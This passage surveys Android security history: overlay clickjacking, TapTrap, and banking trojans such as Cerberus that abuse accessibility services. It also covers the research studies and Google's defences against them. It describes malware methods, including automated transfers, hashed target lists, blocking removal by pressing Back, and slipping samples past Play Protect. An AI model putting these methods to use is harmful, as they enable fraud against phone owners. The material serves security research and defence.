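The researchers reported the attacks in August 2016. Google rated the invisible keyboard grid as a moderate problem. According to Fratantonio and colleagues, Google first classed the attacks that used only accessibility as intended behavior, then rated them as high severity. In November it decided not to fix them because limiting the services "would render the device unusable". In May 2017 Google said it would update the documentation, and a promise that accessibility events don't contain passwords later disappeared from the developer site.

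After the paper attracted wide press coverage, Google said that Play Protect, its malware scanner, would now detect and block such apps, and that Android 8 would add further protection. But looking for apps that combine the two powers would not be enough. Fratantonio pointed out that an app with only the overlay permission could use clickjacking to install a second app that used only accessibility. All the attacks still worked in July 2017 on an up-to-date phone with Android 7.1.2.

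On Android 6.0.1, an attacker didn't need the overlay permission. Toasts are brief messages, such as "Message sent", that any app may show over others. The researchers found that an app could give a toast any appearance and use it as an overlay. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built on this to describe a toast attack that could lure people into enabling accessibility or device administration. Android 7.1.2 already had some protection against this. According to Google's tapjacking guide, Android 12 stopped apps from showing custom toasts while in the background.

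### Fixes from Android 8 to Android 11

Android 8, released in 2017, introduced a new window type for overlays, TYPE_APPLICATION_OVERLAY. Google's *Behavior changes* page for that version explains that these windows always stay beneath critical system windows, such as the status bar and the keyboard. From the notification shade, the user can also open a setting that blocks the overlay. Apps built for older versions could keep using the old window types, but Android placed their windows beneath the new ones.

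According to the Black Hat talk, a preview of Android 8 blocked the keyboard grid attack, and a later preview seemed to block clickjacking of the accessibility warning. But an overlay could still cover another app's login page, so the new window type did little against fake login screens.

Google was slower to end the automatic grants. Developers discovered them in early 2016, when people noticed that apps like Evernote could draw over other apps without having told the user, according to CommonsWare's *SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW* (2016). CommonsWare later called the grants "a very poor decision from a security standpoint". Fratantonio and colleagues had urged Google to stop the grants at once, because that required only a change to the Play Store app, while many phones would never receive a new version of Android.

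Google seems to have done this in January 2019, without an announcement. In *Draw overlay permission for apps installed from Play Store*, a developer called ram (2019) reported that an app had to ask 80 users for the permission in one day, on Android 6.0 to 9. Another developer replied that the change affected only new installations, and that some apps still got the permission automatically, apparently at random. Some devices, including Android TV boxes, had no settings page for granting it, so apps that depended on overlays stopped working on them.

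In Android 10, released later that year, users had to grant the permission themselves even for Play Store apps. Android Police's *Android Q steps up the fight against overlay-based malware* (2019) found that the test version also withdrew it from sideloaded apps after 30 seconds. However, an overlay that was already running stayed on the screen, and the app needed permission again only after a restart. Play Store apps kept the permission until the phone rebooted, according to XDA Developers' *Bubbles in Android Q will fully replace the overlay API*.

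Google also planned to retire overlays. Bubbles, their replacement, offered floating chat windows that the user had to open from a notification. XDA Developers expected overlays to be gone by Android 11. But Bubbles couldn't do everything overlays did, and Android 11 kept the permission to draw over other apps.

### Android 12: blocked touches and hidden overlays

To counter clickjacking, Android 12, released in 2021, blocks touches that have passed through another app's window in an unsafe way. Earlier versions flagged suspicious touches but left the button's developer to decide how to handle them. According to Google's *Behavior changes* page for Android 12, the blocking applies to all apps, including those built for older versions.

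The system makes exceptions for trusted windows, completely transparent windows, and overlays with a combined opacity of at most 0.8, where 1 is solid. An attacker can therefore no longer cover a button with a solid picture and let the touch through. The real button should still be faintly visible behind an overlay at the limit.

The change broke more legitimate apps than Google had expected from its contact with some developers during testing, and a phone manufacturer complained, Rufino writes in *Cap alpha to max if SAW + FLAG_NOT_TOUCHABLE*. Android then began to reduce the opacity of such overlays automatically to the permitted maximum, so that touches would go through again.

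Blocking touches that pass through an overlay doesn't stop an overlay with a hole in it, because a touch in the hole doesn't pass through the overlay. Google calls this partial occlusion and tells developers there are "no default protections" against it. Developers can make their apps check the marker for partly covered windows and ignore such touches.

Android 12 also gave developers a simpler option, which is to ask the system to hide other apps' overlays while their own app's window is on the screen. This works whether or not the overlay has a hole. It comes close to the first rule that Fratantonio and colleagues proposed, but a bank has to choose to use it. The Settings app hides overlays by default, according to mflisar's *Screen overlay (handles) vanish*, a note from a developer whose app's floating handles disappeared there. That should stop the fake tutorial of 2017, since the person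 would see the real accessibility page.

### TapTrap: clickjacking without an overlay

All these defences check for a window on top of the one the person is touching. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) describes an attack that doesn't use such a window. The attack needs no permissions, and it worked on Android 15.

Android lets an app open another app's screen and choose the animation used to show it, such as a slow fade-in. TapTrap uses an animation that leaves the new screen almost invisible. The user still sees the malicious app, but the new screen is in front and receives the touches. Nothing covers the new screen, so there is no overlay to detect or hide.

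The researchers built a game to test this, according to TU Wien, the Vienna university where most of the team works. The player collects points by tapping small bugs on the screen. The game then opens a browser invisibly and places the bugs over its buttons, so that each tap on a bug presses the button beneath it. A malicious app could use the same method to access sensitive data or wipe the phone.

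Beer and colleagues examined 99,705 apps from the Play Store. They found that 76.3% were vulnerable, meaning that an attacker could open them invisibly and trick the user into pressing buttons in them. They found no app carrying out the attack, though their search didn't cover apps from outside the Play Store. They also tested several variants of the attack on 20 people, and each person failed to notice at least one. This result is weaker than the 2017 study's, because some participants may have noticed other variants.

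Browser makers had to fix a related problem in Custom Tabs, a feature that apps use to open web pages. An app could hide a website's request for a sensitive permission behind the opening animation. Beer and colleagues list versions of Firefox before 136 as affected.

Fox News reported in 2025 that Google had acknowledged the flaw in Android and promised a mitigation in a future update, but gave no date. Google also said it would act against any Play Store app that used the technique. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, was also vulnerable, and its developers planned a fix for the next release.

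In December 2025, Google fixed two tapjacking flaws in the part of Android that handles transitions between screens. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48639* (2025), the official record of one flaw, describes how a user could unknowingly grant permissions to an app. MITRE's *CVE-2025-48621* (2025) attributes the other to an insecure default. Google (2025) rated both high severity and supplied fixes for Android 13 to 16. Neither record mentions TapTrap, so it isn't certain that these fixes are the promised mitigation, although they concern the same kind of animation code. Phones that no longer receive security updates will not have either fix.

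More flaws of this type have followed. stack.watch's *Android WindowState.java tapjacking local privilege escalation* (2026) describes one, published in June 2026, that could let attackers trick users of Android 14 to 16 into approving permissions.

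## 2016 to 2022: banking trojans built on the accessibility service

A fake login screen can capture a victim's password, but banks made it increasingly hard to use it from another phone. Criminals responded with on-device fraud, in which they operate the bank's real app on the victim's phone. This required reading the app's screens and pressing its buttons, so the accessibility service became the most useful to them of the four kinds of special access.

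### Why thieves moved to the victim's own phone

For about five years, overlays were the main way to steal banking logins and one-time codes from phones, according to *The Rage of Android Banking Trojans* (2021) by ThreatFabric, a security company that tracks banking malware. Thieves mostly used the stolen details to register their own phones to victims' accounts or to log in through another channel, such as the bank's website.

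A bank can detect signs of either method. It can bind an account to one phone, so that a login from any other phone requires extra proof. It can also compare a phone's characteristics and internet address with those it has seen before. Criminals tried to get around this by copying the characteristics of the victim's phone and routing their own traffic through it. ThreatFabric's *2020* (2020), a review of the malware of the time, explains that banks learned to detect that as well.

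These checks could work well. In *New mobile malware family now also targets Belgian financial apps* (2021), the security company NVISO judged the passwords stolen by trojans aimed at Belgian banks "fairly useless", because the banks' apps had secure procedures for enrolling a phone.

European law gives an idea of what banks look for. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out when a bank may accept a low-risk online payment without strong customer authentication, meaning at least two independent proofs of identity. Among other conditions, the bank must have found no unusual information about the payer's device, no abnormal location, no malware infection and no abnormal spending or behaviour.

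On-device fraud passes a bank's device and location checks because the payment comes from the customer's registered phone, at the customer's real location, through the bank's own app. SecurityWeek quotes ThreatFabric as saying that this leaves anti-fraud systems with "a significantly smaller number of suspicious indicators". A bank may still notice an unusually large payment or a suspicious recipient, or detect the malware itself.

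Strong authentication doesn't necessarily stop the theft either. The European rules require the bank to show the payer the amount and the recipient, and to issue an authentication code valid only for that payment. This helps if a thief tries to alter a payment the customer has already approved. But if malware starts the payment, the bank issues a valid code for a payment to the thief's account, and the malware may be able to read the code on the same phone.

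The criminals behind the Retefe trojan were already controlling victims' phones in 2016 through TeamViewer, a legitimate remote support app. ThreatFabric thinks they took the idea from Windows, where they had long experience and remote control was common in banking malware.

In November 2018, ESET (2018) found a trojan that automated transfers from victims' PayPal accounts. It posed as a battery optimiser in third-party app stores and asked victims to turn on an accessibility service called "Enable statistics". It then showed a notification urging them to open PayPal. Once a victim had logged in, the service pressed the buttons that sent money to the attacker. In ESET's analysis, the trojan tried to send 1,000 euros, and the process took about five seconds.

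This trojan didn't need the PayPal password, and two-factor authentication didn't stop it, because victims logged in and completed the extra step themselves. The theft failed only if the account held too little money and had no card attached, and the trojan could try again each time the victim opened PayPal.

Most desktop banking trojans had been able to make automatic transfers since the early 2010s. The Record reported ThreatFabric's finding that in 2020 this became a standard feature of almost all Android banking trojans too. Gustuff, for example, logged in to an Australian bank's app with the victim's PIN or password, pausing between steps to look more legitimate, and then made a payment. Another trojan, Medusa, could replace the text in whatever field the victim was filling in, so someone who had entered a friend's account number could pass every security check and still end up paying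 the thief.

### How Cerberus took over a phone

In June 2019, ThreatFabric found a trojan called Cerberus for rent on underground forums. Its makers maintained the software and their customers carried out the fraud, so a thief didn't need to know how to program. The makers also promoted Cerberus on Twitter, where they made fun of antivirus companies.

ThreatFabric's *Cerberus* (2019) describes the early stages of an infection. In *DVa*, a study of malware that uses accessibility services, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) examined a sample on a Google Pixel 3 and found automatic transfers that earlier analyses had missed. The two accounts concern different versions of the malware, but together they cover an infection from start to finish.

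Cerberus posed as a video player. All six samples that ThreatFabric lists were named "Flash Player", after the software that many websites once needed for video. (Other trojans arrived through droppers, harmless-looking apps that install malware.) After installation, Cerberus hid its icon and asked the victim to turn on its accessibility service. It also used the phone's motion sensor to count steps, and stayed inactive until the count was high enough. This helped it avoid analysis, because a phone in a malware laboratory usually lies still.

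Once the victim had turned on the accessibility service, Cerberus gave itself further permissions, including those for sending text messages and making calls. MITRE classes this method as input injection, meaning the trojan produces the screen taps itself. Cerberus also turned off Play Protect.

An accessibility service can press Allow on a permission dialog in the user's place, so the dialog no longer protects the user. Some trojans used this to get other kinds of special access. *A new era in mobile banking Trojans*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes a July 2017 version of Svpeng. With accessibility access alone, Svpeng made itself a device administrator, gained the right to draw over other apps and became the default app for text messages. This worked even on fully updated phones.

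Xu and colleagues didn't detect any self-granting in the 349 Cerberus samples they collected in late 2022. Later versions may have dropped it, or the researchers' test may have missed it.

Cerberus then read the name of the app in the foreground from accessibility events. If the app was on its target list, the trojan covered it with a fake login page or credit card form. The first list had 30 apps. Half belonged to banks, and most of the others were for email, messaging or social media.

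The Cerberus sample that Xu and colleagues examined targeted 89 apps already known to be targets for password theft, and 12 more that nobody had reported. It stored the names of these 12 only as hashes, which are codes that are easy to compute from a name but hard to turn back into it. An analyst reading the code could therefore see that Cerberus was looking for certain apps, but not which ones. One of the 12 was Chime, an American mobile banking app.

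1. When the accessibility service starts, Cerberus lists the apps on the phone, computes a hash of each name and compares it with the stored ones.
2. If it finds Chime, it checks that the app is properly installed and can open.
3. It downloads attack code written for Chime from the criminals' server.
4. The victim opens Chime, and Android sends the service an event.
5. Cerberus checks that Chime's home page is on the screen and presses the button for transfers.
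6. It fills in the recipient and the amount, and presses the button that sends the money.

The code for Chime isn't on the phone until step 3, so a scanner that checks the app at installation can't find it.

A bank may ask for a one-time code before it accepts a transfer. From January 2020, a version of Cerberus could copy these codes from the screen of Google Authenticator, an app that generates them on the phone. It could also start TeamViewer, which let a criminal operate the phone remotely. It used a fake lock screen to steal the victim's PIN or unlock pattern. ThreatFabric concluded that the criminals wanted to unlock the phone and commit fraud while its owner wasn't using it.

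Victims who became suspicious had trouble removing the malware. When they opened the settings page for turning off its accessibility service, the malware used the service to press Back or Home and close the page. Xu and colleagues recorded this in 305 of the 349 Cerberus samples. ESET found a similar trick in five apps on Google Play that targeted customers of Brazilian banks. The apps pressed Back repeatedly whenever an antivirus app on their list opened, or when words on the screen suggested the user was uninstalling something. ESET advised victims to restart in Safe Mode and remove the apps there.

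Cerberus's source code leaked in 2020, and other criminals used it to build new trojans. According to the security company Cyble, these include Alien in 2020, ERMAC in 2021 and Phoenix, which appeared in 2024 and reused the original code exactly. ERMAC targeted more than 450 financial and social media apps.

### What any accessibility service could read

Malware could sometimes get a password without a fake page. Fratantonio and colleagues had already reported a keyboard flaw, and *AccessiLeaks* (Naseri, Borges and colleagues, 2019) described another flaw in the password fields themselves. When someone typed in a password field, Android sent an event that exposed the latest character, so a service that collected all these events had the complete password.

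The researchers built a test service that requested none of the optional capabilities, such as reading the contents of windows, and tried it on the login pages of popular apps on Google Play. It could capture passwords in 36 (72%) of the top 50 finance apps that had user accounts and could transfer money, including PayPal. It could do the same in 40 (80%) of the top 50 social media apps, including Facebook and Instagram. The researchers didn't measure how often criminals exploited this weakness.

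Developers could close the gap with a single setting that marks a field as unimportant for accessibility. But a screen reader would then get no information about what the user types there, which would presumably make it harder for blind customers to log in.

Users had little chance of spotting the risk beforehand. Naseri and colleagues found 2,815 apps with an accessibility service in a large archive of Google Play apps, and 55.8% of them declared it in a way that kept it off the permissions list on their store page. The researchers also kept their own password-logging app on Google Play for four months in 2018 and heard nothing from Google. When they tested a tool that warned people that another app might be monitoring their typing, only half of the participants were willing to withhold the information.

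### What 9,850 malware samples did

Xu and colleagues collected their samples between August and December 2022 from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. They chose 9,850 apps that declared an accessibility service and that at least five antivirus programs had flagged.

This kind of malware is hard to analyse because a trojan that attacks Chime may do nothing on a phone that doesn't have Chime installed. The researchers' system, DVa, makes malware behave as though the apps it targets were installed.

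1. DVa holds details of about 37,000 popular apps. When the malware asks Android about installed apps, DVa supplies answers as if these apps were on the phone.
2. It sends the malware false accessibility events, as if each app had just opened. The malware then loads its attack code for the apps it targets.
3. DVa traces the paths through this code to work out which conditions lead to which actions. For example, if the code reads a bank app's screen and then presses buttons there, DVa records an automatic transfer.
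4. It opens settings pages and the power menu, and records whether the malware closes them.

To check DVa's accuracy, the researchers took 20 samples apart by hand. These had 220 targets, counting an app once for each malware family that attacked it, and DVa found 206 of them. It also found all 55 instances of malware protecting itself.

DVa identified 215 targeted apps, including 159 banking apps, from 4,291 of the 9,850 samples. The researchers left another 4,614 samples out of the search for targets because the criminals' servers no longer responded, so the true number of targets is probably higher. They examined ten of the remaining 945 by hand. Six were utilities, such as file managers, that misused accessibility without targeting any particular app, so some of the samples weren't banking malware.

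Each malware sample had an average of 13.9 abuse routines for each app it targeted, and the average for banking apps was 21.1. Many of these routines were variations on the same attack, since DVa distinguished only seven types. A typical technique used 19 different commands to read the screen and about two to act on it.

Password theft continued alongside on-device fraud. Of the 3,579 samples that targeted banking apps, 3,296 (92%) could steal login details, while 755 (21%) could make automatic transfers. Those 755 came from only 12 of the 55 malware families, which is hard to reconcile with ThreatFabric's statement that the feature was standard by 2020. DVa may have missed transfer code that criminals sent only to selected victims, and its count excludes thieves who operated a phone by hand. But criminals were still improving their overlays. In April 2022, according to ThreatFabric, the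 maker of a trojan called Octo changed its fake login pages to capture what victims typed even if they never pressed the login button.

Authenticator apps were also a common target. Only five of the 215 apps were authenticators, but 3,022 samples (70% of those with known targets) attacked at least one of them. In the Bianlian malware family, 471 of 545 samples could open Google Authenticator themselves and copy every code on the screen along with its account name.

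DVa found six ways malware used the accessibility service to stay on the phone. The percentages here are shares of all 9,850 samples, including those whose targets remained unknown.

| Method | What the malware does | Samples | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep its accessibility access | Presses Back or Home when the user opens the accessibility settings | 9,102 | 92% |
| Prevent uninstallation | Does the same on the page with the app's details | 9,024 | 92% |
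| Interfere with the phone's protection | Does the same in the security settings | 8,741 | 89% |
| Gain further privileges | Presses the buttons on permission screens | 4,861 | 49% |
| Remove other apps | Works through the uninstall screens | 4,088 | 42% |
| Keep the phone switched on | Presses Back or Home when the power menu opens | 1,852 | 19% |

The 92% figure therefore applies only to malware that declares an accessibility service. Even so, it shows a serious weakness in Android's design. The user's main way to undo a bad decision is to turn the service off in settings, but the service can detect when the settings page opens and close it.

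Only 157 samples, under 2%, made themselves device administrators. Ransomware had depended on that power in 2014 and 2015, but Xu and colleagues explain that antivirus programs now treat it as a strong sign of malware. Malware with an accessibility service could resist removal without being a device administrator.

The researchers also tried 14 samples on Android 13, and ten installed. Play Protect at first blocked eight of the ten. The researchers then added one trivial file to each of the eight, which changed the apps enough to get them all past the scanner. Once the malware was running with accessibility access, Android 13 stopped none of the behaviour the researchers had seen on Android 9. They assumed that the user had already granted the access, so the test doesn't show how many users would.

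An experimental defence, which limited what accessibility services could do with the information they received, worked better. It stopped malware from recording the screen, but some samples could still move through apps without reading anything, by tapping fixed positions.

App developers can also protect their own apps. Xu and colleagues tested 11 authenticator apps on Android 14 and found that two, 2FAS and Dashlane, hid their codes from untrusted accessibility services. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency app, asked users to shake the phone before it would work alongside such a service. An accessibility service can't do this, but an app would need to offer another way to confirm for disabled people who can't shake a phone.

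### From text messages to notifications

Trojans used to read one-time codes with Android's ordinary permission for text messages. In March 2019, Google restricted which apps could use the permissions for text messages and call logs. ESET (2019) reports that, as a welcome side effect, apps that stole passwords lost an easy way to get the codes too.

In June 2019, about three months later, ESET found apps on Google Play that read the codes from notifications instead. They imitated BtcTurk, a Turkish cryptocurrency exchange whose real app was available only in Turkey. ESET calls them the first known malware to get around the new restrictions.

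When the victim opened the fake app, it asked for notification access and then displayed a login form. After the victim entered a password, the app sent it to the attacker while showing an error message in Turkish that said the service was temporarily unavailable because of a change in the text-message verification system.

The attacker could then try to log in to the real exchange, which would send the victim a code. The fake app watched for notifications from apps with words like "sms", "mail" or "outlook" in their names, and sent their contents to the attacker. It could also dismiss these notifications and silence the phone.

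This method was less reliable than reading the messages directly, because the fake app got only the text that fitted in the notification. That usually included a code sent by text message, but might not include one in a long email. ESET reported the first app after just over 50 installations and the second before it had reached 50. The attacker behind the first app had also made a fake app for Koineks, another Turkish exchange. That app could read notifications but not dismiss them, which ESET took as a sign that criminals were still refining the technique.

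Larger operations soon stole notifications too. ThreatFabric's *Alien* (2020) describes a trojan that combined this with remote control of the phone.

By 2022, Google considered notification access a bigger problem than the permission it had restricted. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google, includes an internal ranking of the 14 most important methods of malware abuse in 2022. Reading text messages through a notification listener came fifth, and reading them with the ordinary permission came ninth. Google gave no ranking for earlier years and didn't explain how it set the order, so the list can't prove that the restriction made criminals switch methods. But together with ESET's findings, it suggests that many switched to notification access, which was still available.

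Using an accessibility service to observe and operate other apps ranked second, behind downloading code after installation, which Cerberus did for its attack on Chime.

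## 2017 to 2021: Google Play's rules on accessibility services

By 2017, password managers, app lockers and automation tools relied on the accessibility service for the same abilities that malware used. LastPass used it to find and fill in login forms in other apps, and the automation tool Tasker used it to press buttons. Android had no narrower interface for most of these jobs.

Google could limit how apps used accessibility services by changing Android or by changing Google Play's rules. Changing the store's rules was quicker because phones didn't need a new version of Android first. Google tried this in 2017, backed down within weeks, and introduced milder rules in 2021.

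### The threat of November 2017

Many families of adware and malware that got onto Google Play used the accessibility service, for example to become device administrators, according to SecurityWeek's *Google May Allow Innovative Use of Android Accessibility Service*. In November 2017, Google emailed developers whose Play Store apps included an accessibility service. In a copy that 9to5Google published, Google told the developer of a battery-saving app that these services were only for helping people with disabilities. Developers had 30 days to explain to users how their app did this. They could instead remove the service or withdraw the app. Google might take down apps whose developers did none of these things.

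The warning didn't define "disabilities", as *Google's Extremely Shortsighted and Bizarre New Restrictions on Accessibility Services* (2017) complained. The warning also put popular apps at risk, including Greenify, which saves battery by putting other apps to sleep. Greenify's developer was "communicating with people in Google" about the problem, according to Android Authority's *Greenify also among those accused of misusing accessibility services* (2017).

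Yanick Fratantonio, a co-author of *Cloak and Dagger*, had helped show how dangerous the service could be but opposed the ban. In *Some thoughts on Google's move to restrict accessibility service* (2017), a post on the blog reyammer, Fratantonio argued that it would hurt honest developers and barely affect criminals. LastPass users could still copy and paste their passwords, but some other apps would have to shut down. Android 8 had just introduced an autofill interface for password managers, but only 0.3% of devices ran that version. Developers might start offering full versions of their apps on their own websites. Their customers would then get used to sideloading, and criminals could set up similar websites with infected copies.

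A criminal with an app on the Play Store could claim that it helped disabled people. Fratantonio doubted that Google could check such claims at scale, and the ban wouldn't affect malware from other stores.

CommonsWare's *AccessibilityServices, Play Store Bans, and API Design* (2017) partly blamed Google's own design. Android 8 let apps respond to swipes across the fingerprint sensor, but only through an accessibility service. The swipes revealed nothing sensitive, yet the ban would have kept most developers from using them. CommonsWare advised keeping dangerous functions in a separate interface from harmless ones, so that a ban on the dangerous ones affects nothing else.

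In early December, Google paused the ban while it evaluated "responsible and innovative uses" of the service, and it asked developers to describe theirs, according to the email that Android Police (2017) published. A new 30-day period would begin only if Google contacted the developer again. Engadget's *Google pauses crackdown on apps that use accessibility features* (2017) reported a pause of another month, but the email gave no end date. In the meantime, developers whose apps had other purposes had to tell users why they needed each capability that their service declared. Google then quietly dropped the threat and encouraged developers to use purpose-built interfaces where they could, as Rahman recounts in *Android 13's New Sideloading Restriction*.

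### What the services were for

Diao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Kindness is a Risky Business*, scanned 91,605 apps collected from Google Play in 2018, including most of the popular ones in every category except games. Only 337 (0.37%) had an accessibility service and so could have been affected by the ban, but more than half of those had over a million installations each.

The researchers worked out each service's purpose from the description its developer wrote for users. Their software picked out phrases such as "stop apps" and used them to sort the services. The table shows six of the purposes and why developers didn't use an ordinary permission for each.

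| Purpose | Share | Why developers used accessibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read notifications | 30.8% | It also worked on versions before Android 4.3, which had no notification listeners |
| Stop background apps | 17.9% | Ordinary apps can't force others to stop, but a service can press the Force Stop button in settings |
| Carry out a series of taps | 7.1% | Android doesn't let ordinary apps send taps to others |
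| Fill in text, mainly passwords | 5.5% | The autofill interface arrived only with Android 8 |
| Detect which app is open | 4.9% | Android 5.0 took the ordinary permission away |
| Install apps | 2.6% | Ordinary apps can't install others silently, but a service can press the Install button |

Another 18.8% of the descriptions were too vague to classify. Only 11 apps mentioned users with disabilities.

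Diao and colleagues count every use that isn't for disabled people as misuse. This standard is strict, and descriptions are an imperfect way to apply it. A tool that carries out a series of taps can help someone with a motor impairment, as the researchers point out, even if its developer never mentions disability. They also concede that, in practice, whether people call something misuse depends mostly on whether users are happy with it.

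They recommend that Google build new interfaces for these purposes, as it had done with autofill. This would let a password manager fill in a login form without being able to read everything else. But older phones wouldn't have the new interfaces, and some purposes are risky in themselves. For example, a new interface for detecting which app is open would help phishing malware again.

### How malware can hijack an honest service

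Diao and colleagues also examined how Android handles accessibility events, and identified three flaws in the design.

- Android doesn't restrict the purposes for which an app may use an accessibility service.
- A service can't be sure where an event came from. Different screens can produce events with the same details, and the service has no direct contact with the app that sent them.
- Any app can create events of its own without a permission, and can fill in false details, including the name of the app that supposedly sent them.

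As a result, malware can exploit a legitimate app's accessibility service without having one itself. The researchers demonstrated this on app stores other than Google Play, some of which used a service to press Install for the user. Their malicious app waited until the store had downloaded an app, then opened the installation screen for a trojan posing as the same app. The events matched those the store's service was designed to respond to, so it pressed Install. At least 11 stores with tens of millions of users were vulnerable, and the malicious app needed only a common permission to read shared storage.

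In their other attack, an app without any permissions sent a false event to an app that replaced Android's status bar. The status bar app then displayed a notification that seemed to come from a bank, and tapping it opened a fake login page. Google acknowledged the problem and paid the researchers $200.

A rule about developers' intentions wouldn't prevent such attacks, because the hijacked apps were doing what their users wanted. Kleidermacher and colleagues also warn that the risk of abuse is higher for people who already have accessibility services turned on. In Google's survey, 7% of smartphone users in Germany and 78% in Kenya used accessibility features. But one of the most common features was adjusting the text size, which doesn't require an accessibility service, so the share of users at higher risk is probably smaller.

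### The rules of 2021

By 2021, there were recommended alternatives for many features that had depended on accessibility services, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. Google announced new store rules that summer. XDA Developers gave the deadline as October 15, but Google now says the rules took effect on November 3, 2021, for apps built for Android 12 or later.

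This time Google didn't try to stop other uses, and it tells developers, "We are not blocking use of this API". It created the Accessibility Tool label, which a developer claims by setting the isAccessibilityTool value in the service's configuration file. Only apps whose primary purpose is to support people with disabilities may use the label. Google's examples are screen readers, Braille systems, and systems that people with motor impairments control by switches or voice. Tools for people with cognitive impairments can also qualify.

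Antivirus programs, automation tools, password managers and launchers don't qualify as accessibility tools. Neither does a voice assistant for the general public, even if it helps some people with motor impairments.

All these developers have to complete a declaration form. For an Accessibility Tool, the developer describes a core feature that needs the service, the types of disability it is for, and the intended users. For any other app, the developer states why it needs the service and what personal data it collects or shares. The possible reasons on the form include advertising and marketing. Google also wants a video. If the app is not labelled an Accessibility Tool, the video must show what happens when the user consents and when the user refuses.

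Apps without the label must also tell users what data they collect through the service and how they use or share it. This notice must appear inside the app during normal use, separately from other notices about personal data. The user must actively agree, for example by ticking a box, and then accept Android's own warning.

The compromise let LastPass and Tasker carry on, although XDA Developers expected some developers to drop useful features. Labelled apps don't have to show the extra notice, so blind users can start using a screen reader without getting through another screen, but disabled people who depend on an ordinary automation app still see the notice. Google later banned unlabelled apps from using the service to plan and carry out actions on their own, and Android 17 blocks them from the service altogether in the optional Advanced Protection mode, according to ThaiCERT's *Android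 17 Enhances Security by Restricting Accessibility API Access* (2026).

### Where the store rules stop

Google's reviewers can judge only what a developer submits. Xu and colleagues expect malware to get past them by downloading malicious code later or adding it in an update. Cerberus already used the first method to get its code for attacking Chime. Criminals who distribute malware through a website don't have to fill in Google's form.

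Android 12 added a reminder that also covers apps from outside the store. Rahman describes a notification titled "check access settings", which appears 24 hours after the user turns on an accessibility service. Android exempts only apps that have the Accessibility Tool label and came from a trusted store, such as Google Play. It presumably requires the trusted store because any developer can add the label to a configuration file.

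The reminder may help someone who turned on a service without much thought and then forgot about it. But malware can do its damage within the first day, as Rahman notes, and the PayPal trojan of 2018 needed only about five seconds to send money. Malware that closes the accessibility settings could also stop the user from acting on the reminder.

### A service split into modules

In *A11y and Privacy don’t have to be mutually exclusive*, Huang, Backes and Bugiel (2021) proposed that Android itself should control what a service does with the information it reads. They first studied 95 apps to find out whether Android could tell honest services from malicious ones. Of these, 55 were malware, 35 were utilities such as password managers, and five were for disabled people.

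The services' settings didn't distinguish the apps for disabled people from the malware. All eight services in the apps for disabled people received events from every app on the phone, as did 49 of the 57 services in the malware. Their methods were also similar. For example, an app that people control with their face and a banking trojan both read the screen and press buttons.

The researchers did find differences in what triggered an action and where the data went. Apps for disabled people usually responded to a user action, such as a gesture, while malware often started by itself. A screen reader turned text into speech, while spyware sent it over the internet.

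Huang and colleagues therefore split an app's accessibility work into as many as three modules, each in its own sandbox.

- A **frontend module** detects what the user wants, for example from the camera.
- An **accessibility module** reads the screen or presses buttons.
- A **backend module** produces the output, such as speech.

A policy determines what each module may use and where its output may go. The rest of the app passes data between modules, but it normally receives only a handle, which refers to the data without letting the app open it. The system records which module produced the data, so the app can't substitute other data.

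The researchers converted two real apps. One was TalkBack, Google's screen reader, where they converted the core function of reading aloud whatever the user touches. The accessibility module collects the text, and the backend module can speak it but can't save it or send it anywhere. Neither module can press buttons, so a complete screen reader would need further permissions.

EVA Facial Mouse lets people move a pointer with their head. The frontend module calculates the pointer's position from the camera image, and the accessibility module clicks there without reading the button's label.

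The conversion added about 8 milliseconds to TalkBack's response time and 14 to EVA Facial Mouse's, too little for people to notice. It took more work from developers, since the researchers had to change over 3,000 of TalkBack's roughly 27,000 lines of code. But developers of other apps wouldn't have to do anything, so a bank wouldn't need to hide account numbers from screen readers to protect them.

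### Testing the modules against malware

This is the experimental defence that Xu and colleagues tested in the DVa study. They built their own version from the published description and added it to Android 13. The ten malware samples that installed showed 28 harmful behaviours without the defence and 17 with it. (Xu and colleagues report that 40% of behaviours survived, but they compare the 17 with the 42 they had seen on Android 9, where all 14 samples ran. Compared with the 28, it was 61%.)

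The defence stopped all five screen-recording cases, but in six of nine cases malware could still move through other apps by tapping fixed positions.

Huang and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness, writing that a module could click "blindly" and succeed if the positions suited the screen size and the malware knew what was on the screen. They proposed a frontend module from a trusted source, such as one that comes with the phone. Android would record where the user wanted to click and reject clicks anywhere else. Xu and colleagues describe only restrictions on data flows in their version, so their test probably doesn't show how well this proposal would work.

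Limiting what a service can read therefore protects private information but doesn't reliably prevent theft. To prevent theft, Android also has to check whether the user wanted each click. A head movement or a spoken command might confirm this, but an automation app is useful because it presses buttons while its owner does something else. Huang and colleagues leave open how to support such apps, since their behaviour may look too much like malware's. They also leave users to approve each app's policy, although they acknowledge that people have coped badly even with Android's simpler permission requests.

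## 2022 to 2023: restricted settings for apps installed outside a store

Google Play's rules didn't cover apps downloaded from websites, and a banking trojan called FluBot reached its victims that way. According to Rahman, FluBot sent text messages with a link to a fake FedEx app, and attacked banking apps once the victim had installed the fake app and turned on its accessibility service. Android 12's reminder could come too late to help.

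Android 13, which Google released on August 15, 2022, introduced restricted settings for apps installed outside a store. Earlier versions let the user turn on an accessibility service in the same way wherever the app came from. Android 13 kept that process for apps from a store, but it blocked the switch for sideloaded apps, even those identical to a store copy, until the user had gone through several extra steps.

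An app's source is only rough evidence of whether it is safe, but sideloaded apps skip the checks that official stores carry out. Google told Rahman's employer, the software company Esper, that the restriction was not meant to affect any app store, including sideloaded ones such as F-Droid, which distributes free and open-source apps. Android therefore needed a way to recognise a store that Google had never approved.

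### How Android inferred an app's source

App stores normally use session-based installation, in which the store opens an installation session with the system and manages the process itself. Browsers, email apps and messaging apps usually hand the downloaded file to Android's own installer, which is less work for their developers. Android 13 therefore treated an app installed through another app's session as coming from a store.

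Android recorded an app's source as a label. Ricky Wai, a Google engineer, wrote the code for the labels in early 2022. His code change, *Add a new API to let app installer to flag package source* (2022), lets an installer label an app as coming from a store, a local file, a downloaded file or some other source. If the installer doesn't choose a label, the source counts as unspecified.

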